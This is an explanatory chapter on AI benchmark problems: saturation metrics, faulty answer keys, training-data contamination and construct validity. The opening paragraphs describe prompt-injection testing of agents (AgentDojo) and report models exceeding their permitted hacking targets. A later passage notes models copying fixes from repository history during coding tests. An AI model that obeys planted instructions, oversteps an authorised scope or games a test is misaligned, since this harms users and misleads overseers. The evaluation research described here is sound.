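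Agents created a danger that none of these suites covered. An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across text planted by an attacker and follow it as if it were an instruction from the user. AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this in simulated settings such as a bank account and a travel agency. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, which combine those tasks with hidden instructions. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's instructions. The first check would catch an agent that resisted every attack by ignoring all incoming text, because it would fail most of its tasks.

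When the suite launched, the leading models completed fewer than two thirds of its tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than a quarter of cases. More recent suites also test for harm that an agent causes without being attacked. OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use consists of tasks that staff chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. On it, GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0 percent. Another OpenAI test used difficult or impossible hacking tasks to check whether a model would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed both tests and ran them on its own models, and outside researchers cannot repeat them because there is no public version.

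## When a benchmark stops telling models apart

Leading developers have largely stopped reporting scores on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no score on either test for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although Indian models do best on these tests. Saturation is the obvious explanation, but a developer may also leave out a test to save money or to make its model look better. To establish that a test is saturated, researchers therefore need the scores themselves and a rule for deciding when they are too close to tell models apart.

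### What counts as saturation

The simplest rules use a fixed threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) treats a benchmark as saturated when leading models score above 90 percent. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) instead requires more than half of the tested models to score above 80 percent. SNIPS, a test of sorting smart-home requests into seven types, easily meets this second rule, because 32 of 41 models passed 80 percent. One of them scored 91.4 percent despite doing very poorly on similar tests. Fixed thresholds can mislead, however. If five models score 91, 93, 95, 97 and 99 percent on a large test, they are all above 90 percent, but their scores are still far enough apart to rank them.

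Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are also near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. Saturation therefore depends on which models are compared, and a test that no longer separates the best models may still be useful for comparing smaller ones.

This definition doesn't use human performance, because models can all beat the human score and still differ clearly from one another. Human scores are also often missing or measured differently across studies.

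When the leading models score about the same but well below the maximum, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated. A new kind of model may then pull ahead and make the test useful again. Akhtar and Reuel's slides *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example. Progress on this set of abstract puzzles resumed after a breakthrough in model design.

Models can saturate a benchmark without mastering the skill it tests. If the test is valid and covers the skill well, a group of models near the ceiling has probably learned the skill. But if the test is too short or too shallow, models near the ceiling can still differ in how reliably they work.

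### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how close the top scores are with an index between 0 and 1. If the best model scores 95 percent on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92 percent, the index compares this three-point gap with the gap that could arise by chance from the choice of items.

The calculation begins with an effective test size. Ordinary statistics would use all 400 items, but Akhtar and colleagues raise the number of items to the power 0.5, which is the same as taking its square root:

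effective size = 400^0.5 = 20.

The next step is the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary if the test had used other items of the same kind. For a score s, the uncertainty depends on s(1 − s), so it shrinks as a model approaches 100 percent. Combining the two models gives

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 20 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 20) ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8 percentage points. Dividing the gap by this error gives the ratio R:

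R = 0.03 / 0.078 ≈ 0.39.

The last step converts R to the index:

index = exp(−R²) ≈ 0.86.

Identical scores would give an index of 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap between scores grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index from 0.7 up to 0.9 high and one of 0.9 or more very high, so this benchmark counts as highly saturated.

If the effective size is all 400 items, the standard error for the same models drops to 1.7 points, R rises to 1.72 and the index falls to about 0.05, which counts as low. The gap is still less than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A benchmark can therefore have a low index even when a standard test cannot separate its first and fifth models.

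Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have extremely small standard errors. But this choice makes the index greatly overstate the uncertainty. In the 400-item example, the fifth model would have to drop to about 73 percent for its gap from the leader to reach 1.96 standard errors. With the full test size, a drop to 91.5 percent would be enough.

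Published examples from the study show how much this matters. The last column below applies the same formula with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
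| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for all 60 benchmarks in their study using both the square root of the test size and the full test size. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3 percent) kept the same label. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

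It also tests only half of the definition. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, which means the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, which they describe as stagnated rather than solved, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are about 79 percent.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when applying the index to different kinds of task. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had a high index, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing has a permanent limit, because what counts as good depends partly on readers' tastes, which the prompt cannot fully specify. The scores fit this explanation, but inconsistent grading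 or a temporary lull in progress would produce similar scores.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that developers used repeatedly and that had enough recent scores, then added others to fill gaps such as languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark.

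The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, but this count depends on using the square root of the test size. Using the full test size can only lower the index, so the count would be at most 29 and probably much smaller.

Older benchmarks had a higher index on average. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of the index when the researchers analysed many properties together. The number of citations no longer made a reliable difference once they took age into account. They think scores converge because developers keep improving their models against the same target. That is plausible, but the study compares benchmarks at a single point in time, so it cannot show the cause.

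The finding that larger tests saturate less is partly circular, because the index is calculated partly from test size. If the benchmark with scores of 95 and 92 percent had 10,000 items instead of 400, its index would fall from 0.86 to 0.48 with no change in the scores. More items make small differences easier to detect, but a regression on this index cannot show how much they delay saturation.

Multiple-choice and free-answer tests were similarly saturated. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also newer. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better, though they note that differences in age could distort this comparison, among others.

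Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private test sets, whose questions or answers the public cannot see, saturate less than public ones. According to the slides, private test sets have "no protective effect" once developers know what kind of questions to expect.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support such a firm conclusion. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, a simple count would not have reached the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, because four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all fall outside the highly saturated group about 6.5 percent of the time. Comparing the index values themselves uses more information and could detect a very strong effect, but an estimate based on four benchmarks would still be rough. The study does not establish whether secrecy delays saturation.

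### Estimating ability from correct answers

When every leading model gets an item right, the score no longer separates them, but the transcripts may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether those differences can predict how well a model will do on harder items.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. In the main experiment, they predicted the abilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year all solved it. The researchers measured each model's actual ability on the remaining items, with a formula similar to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The prediction methods used only correct transcripts from up to 100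 saturated items in each subject, so they could not simply count mistakes.

The best method used a language model as a judge. The judge received two correct transcripts for the same item and had to pick the one from the more capable model. The researchers repeated each comparison with the order reversed. They first ran the judge on pairs of older models of known ability to measure how often it preferred the stronger model for a given difference in ability. They then used its choices between old and new models to place each new model on the same scale.

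The researchers compared pairwise judging with a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous group. Pairwise judging reduced the mean squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, a 5.3-fold improvement. Squaring the errors exaggerates the gain, since the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline is also weak because it assumes that new models are no better than the last ones. A forecast that extended the recent trend would probably do better, so pairwise judging may have a smaller advantage over it.

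Rating transcripts one at a time, or using measures such as length and wording, gave no significant improvement over the baseline across the four subjects. Pairwise judging gave a significant improvement overall, but when each subject was considered separately, the improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Agents in those subjects take many steps, so two successful attempts can look quite different.

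The judge may be responding to the presence of a derivation rather than its accuracy. On one physics item, two models gave the same correct answer, and the judge chose the one with the longer derivation whichever answer came first. It missed a mathematical slip in that derivation. The chosen model was in fact the stronger one, but if developers started training models to score well with such a judge, thorough-looking transcripts could become a poor sign of ability.

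The method failed badly on the first wave of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics in early 2025, its squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a serious weakness for safety decisions, because the method missed a jump in ability when a warning would have been most useful.

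The advantage also shrank under a stricter definition of saturation. Pairwise judging had 19 percent of the baseline's error in the main experiment, but 49 percent when the researchers kept only items that every old and new model in the comparison had solved. Under this stricter definition, the advantage was largest in coding, at 19 percent of the baseline's error. In science, pairwise judging did worse than the baseline, with 118 percent of its error.

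### Choosing a remedy

The most direct remedy is to use harder items, which works as long as some models, but not all, can solve them. In the index study, the top five models were 11.4 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with one point on MATH-500. But harder items take longer to write and check, and scores on the new test can't be added to the old test's series.

Replacing a benchmark's questions addresses contamination, which is a different problem from saturation. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, yet it had the highest saturation index of the five examples. If models can all answer a certain kind of question, new questions of the same difficulty will not separate them. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend updating benchmarks, and updates can help with saturation if each one raises the difficulty. The transcript study points out that it is hard to write and verify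 new questions as fast as models improve.

A larger benchmark can separate models whose real difference is small. By the usual formula, the difference between scores of 95 and 92 percent becomes significant at about 520 items, and the difference between 95 and 94 percent at about 4,000. Writing 4,000 short questions is practical, but writing 4,000 tasks like FrontierCode's would take over 160,000 hours. Adding items doesn't help when there is no real difference between the models, or when their remaining errors come from faulty questions.

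An easier step is to compare the models item by item. The usual formula for comparing two scores treats them as independent, although the models answer the same questions. Suppose that on a 400-item test the best model misses 20 items and the fifth-best misses 32. If the fifth-best misses the same 20 plus another 12, all 12 disagreements favour the best model, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 trials. If they share no mistakes, the disagreements split 32 to 20, which chance could easily explain. Both cases give the same totals, 95 and 92 percent, so benchmark operators should publish results for each item where they can do so without exposing the questions.

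Akhtar and colleagues also want benchmark authors to report uncertainty and scores for separate skills, and to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. In their slides, they warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because regulators often cannot update the lists as quickly as the tests lose their value.

Reading transcripts can keep an existing test useful for longer. Judging the transcripts cost between $55 and $105 for each half-year of models, and about $6 was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity. Many developers hide their models' reasoning, and predictions made without it were much less accurate in three of the four subjects. In coding, the method still beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tested.

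Transcripts cannot fully replace harder items, because the judge's choices mean little until researchers have measured the abilities of some reference models on items that still separate them. Those measurements also go out of date. In science, the squared error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 when the reference models came from the previous half-year and 10.39 when they came from 2023.

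## Wrong answer keys and leaked test questions

Some benchmarks mark correct answers wrong, either because the answer key is mistaken or because the grading software requires something the question didn't ask for. A model that answers every question correctly can then score below 100 percent. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can raise its score above that level without making the model any better, because it may have memorized the expected answers, including the mistaken ones.

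### How faulty items cap a score

Suppose the answer key for 50 of a benchmark's 500 items marks every correct answer wrong. A perfect model scores 90 percent. A model that solves 98 percent of the sound items scores 88.2 percent, and one that solves 94 percent of them scores 84.6 percent. The scores still rank the models correctly, but they exaggerate how often the models fail. The better model appears to fail about 12 percent of the items, although it fails only 2 percent of the sound ones.

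Faulty items and leaked answers can also put models in the wrong order when scores are near the maximum. Say model A solves all 450 sound items on a 500-item test and scores 90 percent. Model B solves only 440, but its training data included the answer key, and it gives the expected wrong answer on 20 of the faulty items. It scores 92 percent and ranks first, and readers of the leaderboard can't tell that its lead came from memorized answers.

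### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks are prone to grading errors because many reuse tests that a project's developers wrote to check one repair. Developers had screened SWE-bench Verified before its release, but Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5 to 10 percent of its 500 items were still faulty. Of the 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved, they examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid.

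OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. An unfair test is one reason a model struggles. The 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of all 500, which is a minimum because 362 problems were not audited. The tests for those 362 evidently accept at least one solution, since o3 kept passing them, but they could also accept wrong ones.

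In 49 of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct repair does not need. One problem requires a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26 problems, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, the developers of one project had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

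If all 82 problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier, so the leading models would have been close to that limit. However, the limit was not strict, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

Memory can help a model meet test requirements that are missing from a problem's description. For one problem, from the web framework Django, a solution must include a parameter named `edit_only` to pass the tests, but the description does not explicitly require it. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and wrote the code accordingly.

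OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the reference repair and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models could reproduce some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced the repair with its exact line numbers.

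These replies are strong evidence that all three models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. OpenAI published examples rather than a count for each model, so there is no way to subtract the effect from the models' scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to resist contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's open-source problems come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale expected developers of commercial models to avoid such code. The benchmark also has a private part that uses code from startups.

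The replacement had its own faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 random problems. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One problem required letting people register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another project, the "is not one of" operator originally behaved like "is one of". The benchmark kept the tests from before the developers fixed this bug, so a correct solution fails.

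OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged problem several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged problem and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

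The faults included overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Some faults lowered scores and others raised them. If the tests for all 249 problems had rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would have scored 65.9 percent. The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model at 80.3 percent passes about 587 problems, and at least 105 of those must be among the ones the engineers called broken. Weak tests, good guesses at unstated requirements and memorization could all have contributed to those passes.

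A model can also find the answer during the test. Software projects keep a history of every change, and that history may contain the fix the model is supposed to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way. As a precaution, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the problem report and cuts off network access, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

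### The correction of FrontierMath

Answer keys can be wrong even for mathematics problems with a single checkable answer. When Epoch AI had experts review a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time, they found errors in about one in 20. In a later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be cautious, though it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of problems.

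In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI followed it with a full human review. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent. The corrected version, released that June, has 338 problems.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had lowered every model's score at about the same rate. The errors had a greater effect on estimates of how much models could still improve. On the old Tiers 1 to 3, 128 of 300 problems had errors. If correct answers to all 128 were marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 57 percent, not far above the 50 percent that GPT-5.4 Pro scored before the correction. The true maximum was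 probably somewhat higher, because a problem can contain an error and still have a usable answer key.

Reviewers initially underestimated the errors in both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. An expert needs hours to check a research-level problem by hand, but a strong model can check hundreds and flag suspicious ones for experts. OpenAI also says better models have made faults easier to find. However, an audit that starts from the items models fail, as OpenAI's did for SWE-bench Verified, will find errors that lowered models' scores but miss errors that raised them, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

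### Omni-MATH and the errors of judges

A sound question with a correct key can still produce a wrong score if the judge misreads the answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) separates these sources of error in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems.

A mathematician read all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6 percent), sometimes only to repair formatting, and labelled 247 (5.6 percent) as unsuitable for a judge that compares final answers. Of the labelled problems, 115 ask for a proof, although the key contains only a short statement such as "proven". Another 61 depend on an image, which was usually missing. GPT-5 correctly replied to 28 of these that it lacked the information to solve them, but one judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong.

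Five models then answered the 4,181 remaining problems. Every answer was graded by both Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's creators trained to grade answers, and GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and traced 14 to the dataset, mostly to wrong or incomplete answer keys. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4 percent of the time, usually because it did not recognise that two expressions were equal. It rejected one answer that differed from the key only in how far a fraction was simplified.

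Omni-Judge's errors did not affect all models equally. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same whether Omni-Judge or GPT-5 mini graded them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 scored clearly lower with Omni-Judge. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where one model's score differed by 12 points. A faulty judge can therefore change a ranking that evenly distributed errors in the answer key would not affect.

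The mathematicians examined only answers on which the judges disagreed, so the study cannot show what share of all lost points comes from the dataset, the judge or the model. The sample would exclude any mistake that both judges made. GPT-5 mini was also told to treat the key as correct, and it rejected good answers whenever the key was wrong.

GPT-5's answer to one Omni-MATH problem suggests a leak. The problem asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem of a certain 2023 competition. Nobody could work this out without the competition papers, but GPT-5 answered correctly. A single item cannot rule out a lucky guess.

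### Searching the training data

A developer can look for leaks by comparing its training data with the benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical filter. The filter searches for sequences of eight words or word pieces that a training document shares with any of 208 benchmarks, gives rare sequences more weight, and removes documents that match closely enough. At most 0.026 percent of the documents in any type of data matched. The developers acknowledge that the filter will miss paraphrased or translated test items.

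A tiny share of the training data can match many test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also searched for training texts similar in meaning to benchmark questions and used a language model to check the candidates. The removed samples, about 0.09 percent of those used in the later stages of training, matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0 percent of the total, across 22 of 30 benchmarks.

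Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual filters miss in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are texts that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9 percent of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. They then ran published filters on the duplicates.

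| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 13 matching words in a row | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4: 50 matching characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, a common programming task, and a model that has seen many examples of it has learned a normal skill. But Spiesberger and colleagues also found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, copied word for word into one of Olmo 3's training sets. Olmo's developers had reported results on that benchmark and have since fixed the error.

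To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half they left out. When they mixed in duplicates at 4 per 10,000 training items, their estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally, scores on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The experiment shows that such duplicates can raise scores, but the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so it doesn't show what happened to MuSR scores in practice. The gains did not carry over to a related test of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test anyway.

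### Testing the model for leaks

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to look for leaked test questions by prompting the model. Asking it to recite test items, as OpenAI did, can give convincing evidence of a leak. But a failure to recite an item doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have learned from the item without being able to quote it, or a different prompt might have worked.

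Statistical methods look for subtler traces, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test item. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that these signals are weak in modern models and sensitive to small changes in wording. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 such audits reached the correct result.

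A negative result may only mean that the test was too weak. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that an audit can detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m).

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the average signals of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. The constant 2.486 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of finding the leak and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With 500 items and a gap of half a standard deviation, the smallest detectable share is

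2.486 / (0.5 × √500) ≈ 0.22.

The audit would usually miss a leak of 50 items, because it can only detect leaks of about 110 or more. It would need almost 2,500 items to detect a leak of 10 percent. The formula is only a rough guide, because it was unreliable for small samples in the researchers' own experiments.

Another approach is to write a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If people do equally well on both tests but a model scores 90 percent on the old one and 80 percent on the new one, the model has probably seen some of the old questions. The comparison fails if the new questions are harder or easier than intended. It can also miss duplicates in the training data if they help the model with new questions of the same type as well as the old ones. In the MuSR experiment, scores on the seen and unseen halves improved equally, so comparing them would not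 have revealed the duplicates.

Epoch AI can make a similar comparison because it withholds part of FrontierMath from OpenAI, which has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the shared problems and 55 percent of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Tiers 1 to 3 have so few withheld problems that the comparison would reliably detect only an advantage of well over 15 percentage points.

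Researchers can also compare a model's scores on test items published before and after its training cut-off. A sharp drop on the later items suggests that the model memorized the earlier ones. But items from different periods can differ in difficulty, and a new item may closely resemble an old one. Brand and Denain mention a model that did better on problems published after its cut-off, the opposite of what contamination would cause. The sample was small, and the later problems may have been easier.

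### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping a test private is the most direct defence against contamination, but it can also keep errors hidden for longer. FrontierMath's errors lasted a year and a half, while an outsider could publish faults in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro a day after OpenAI recommended it. Public tests are not always corrected quickly, though, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. Privacy is also incomplete, because testers who run a private benchmark on a company's hosted model send the questions to that company's servers.

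Refreshing a test with new questions limits how long a leak can affect scores. But every new batch needs its own answer key, which people have had little time to check for mistakes. New questions of a familiar type also don't remove the advantage that Spiesberger and colleagues found on unseen items, so refreshing works best when the new questions require different methods.

For benchmarks that stay public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that help developers find test material and exclude it from training. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them, and they don't help when someone copies a question without the marker.

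Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, hidden test requirements, leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of items. In the example with 50 faulty items, the second score would put the models back in the right order, with model A at 100 percent on the 450 sound items and model B at 97.8 percent. The second score would not help if the sound items had leaked, so a leaderboard needs to check for both faulty items and leaks.

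## Whether a score measures what its name says

A benchmark with a correct answer key and no leaked questions can still mislead if it doesn't measure what its name says. A test called "reasoning" may mostly reward careful reading, and a test called "safety" may mostly reward general ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or property a benchmark is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and have to infer them from people's answers.

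### Content, prediction and agreement

Content validity is the extent to which a benchmark's items cover everything its name refers to. Problems from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that scores on them would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Benchmarks can also omit whole subjects. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) made up 61.6 percent of the relevant coverage. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

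Predictive validity is how well scores predict results outside the test. High scores on written biology questions, for example, poorly predicted how much models helped the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

Researchers can also compare how different tests rank the same models. A test's ranking should be similar to those from tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less similar to those from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a test of social bias ranks models the way reasoning tests do, it may be measuring reasoning.

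### From a 90 percent score to an ability

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and its developer concludes that the model can reason logically. The conclusion depends on five premises.

| Premise | How it could fail | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate | The model remembers leaked answers, or the grader makes mistakes | Audits of the key and grader, leak checks |
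| The model would do about as well on other problems of this kind | The developer reported the luckiest of several runs | A margin of error and a count of the versions and settings tried |
| The problems cover the whole ability | Word problems leave out proofs and legal arguments | A definition of the ability and a plan for sampling from it |
| The score reflects that ability and not another | Weak arithmetic or an odd answer format costs the model points | Separate tests of the side skills, an analysis of errors, comparisons with other tests |
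| The ability carries over to the intended use | Real problems come with missing or irrelevant facts | Results from real work |

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example and consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics questions. Contamination has probably raised its scores, since models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. It is harder to justify treating the scores as evidence of logical reasoning, because GSM8K's designers attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much each contributes. A developer who claimed only that the model can solve grade-school word problems would need little beyond the first two premises.

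### Reviews of 445 and 210 benchmarks

To find out how often benchmark designers supply such evidence, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword, then to 522 with a language model. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

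About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions to be contested, which left about 41 percent of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare models in 16 percent, and 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity.

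These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76 percent of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including several of the most widely quoted ones.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they cover, how they quantify risk and how they connect scores to real harm. They found that 170 (81 percent) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Fixed test items make this partly unavoidable, but other shortcomings are easier to avoid. For 79 percent of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass-fail rate, which counts a rude reply the same as a dangerous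 one. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In 68 percent, the model receives a single message, although many people use chatbots in long conversations.

Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as proxies of proxies. A designer reduces an idea such as "harm" to a set of prompts, then reduces the model's replies to a number. Halving a toxicity score therefore doesn't necessarily halve the harm users experience.

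As a remedy, they propose combining failure rates with estimates of how many people are exposed and how serious each failure would be. They tried this method on chatbots' responses to US teenagers in mental-health crises. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 percent of the time in scenarios involving suicide attempts, but the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health agency could use the burden estimate to set priorities, but the estimate would mislead someone who wanted to know which model responds better.

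### Whether safety scores track general capability

If a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, a developer can report progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (2024), which named this problem, found that many safety benchmarks ranked models much as a general capability score did. It recommends designing safety benchmarks so that greater capability alone does not raise the score.

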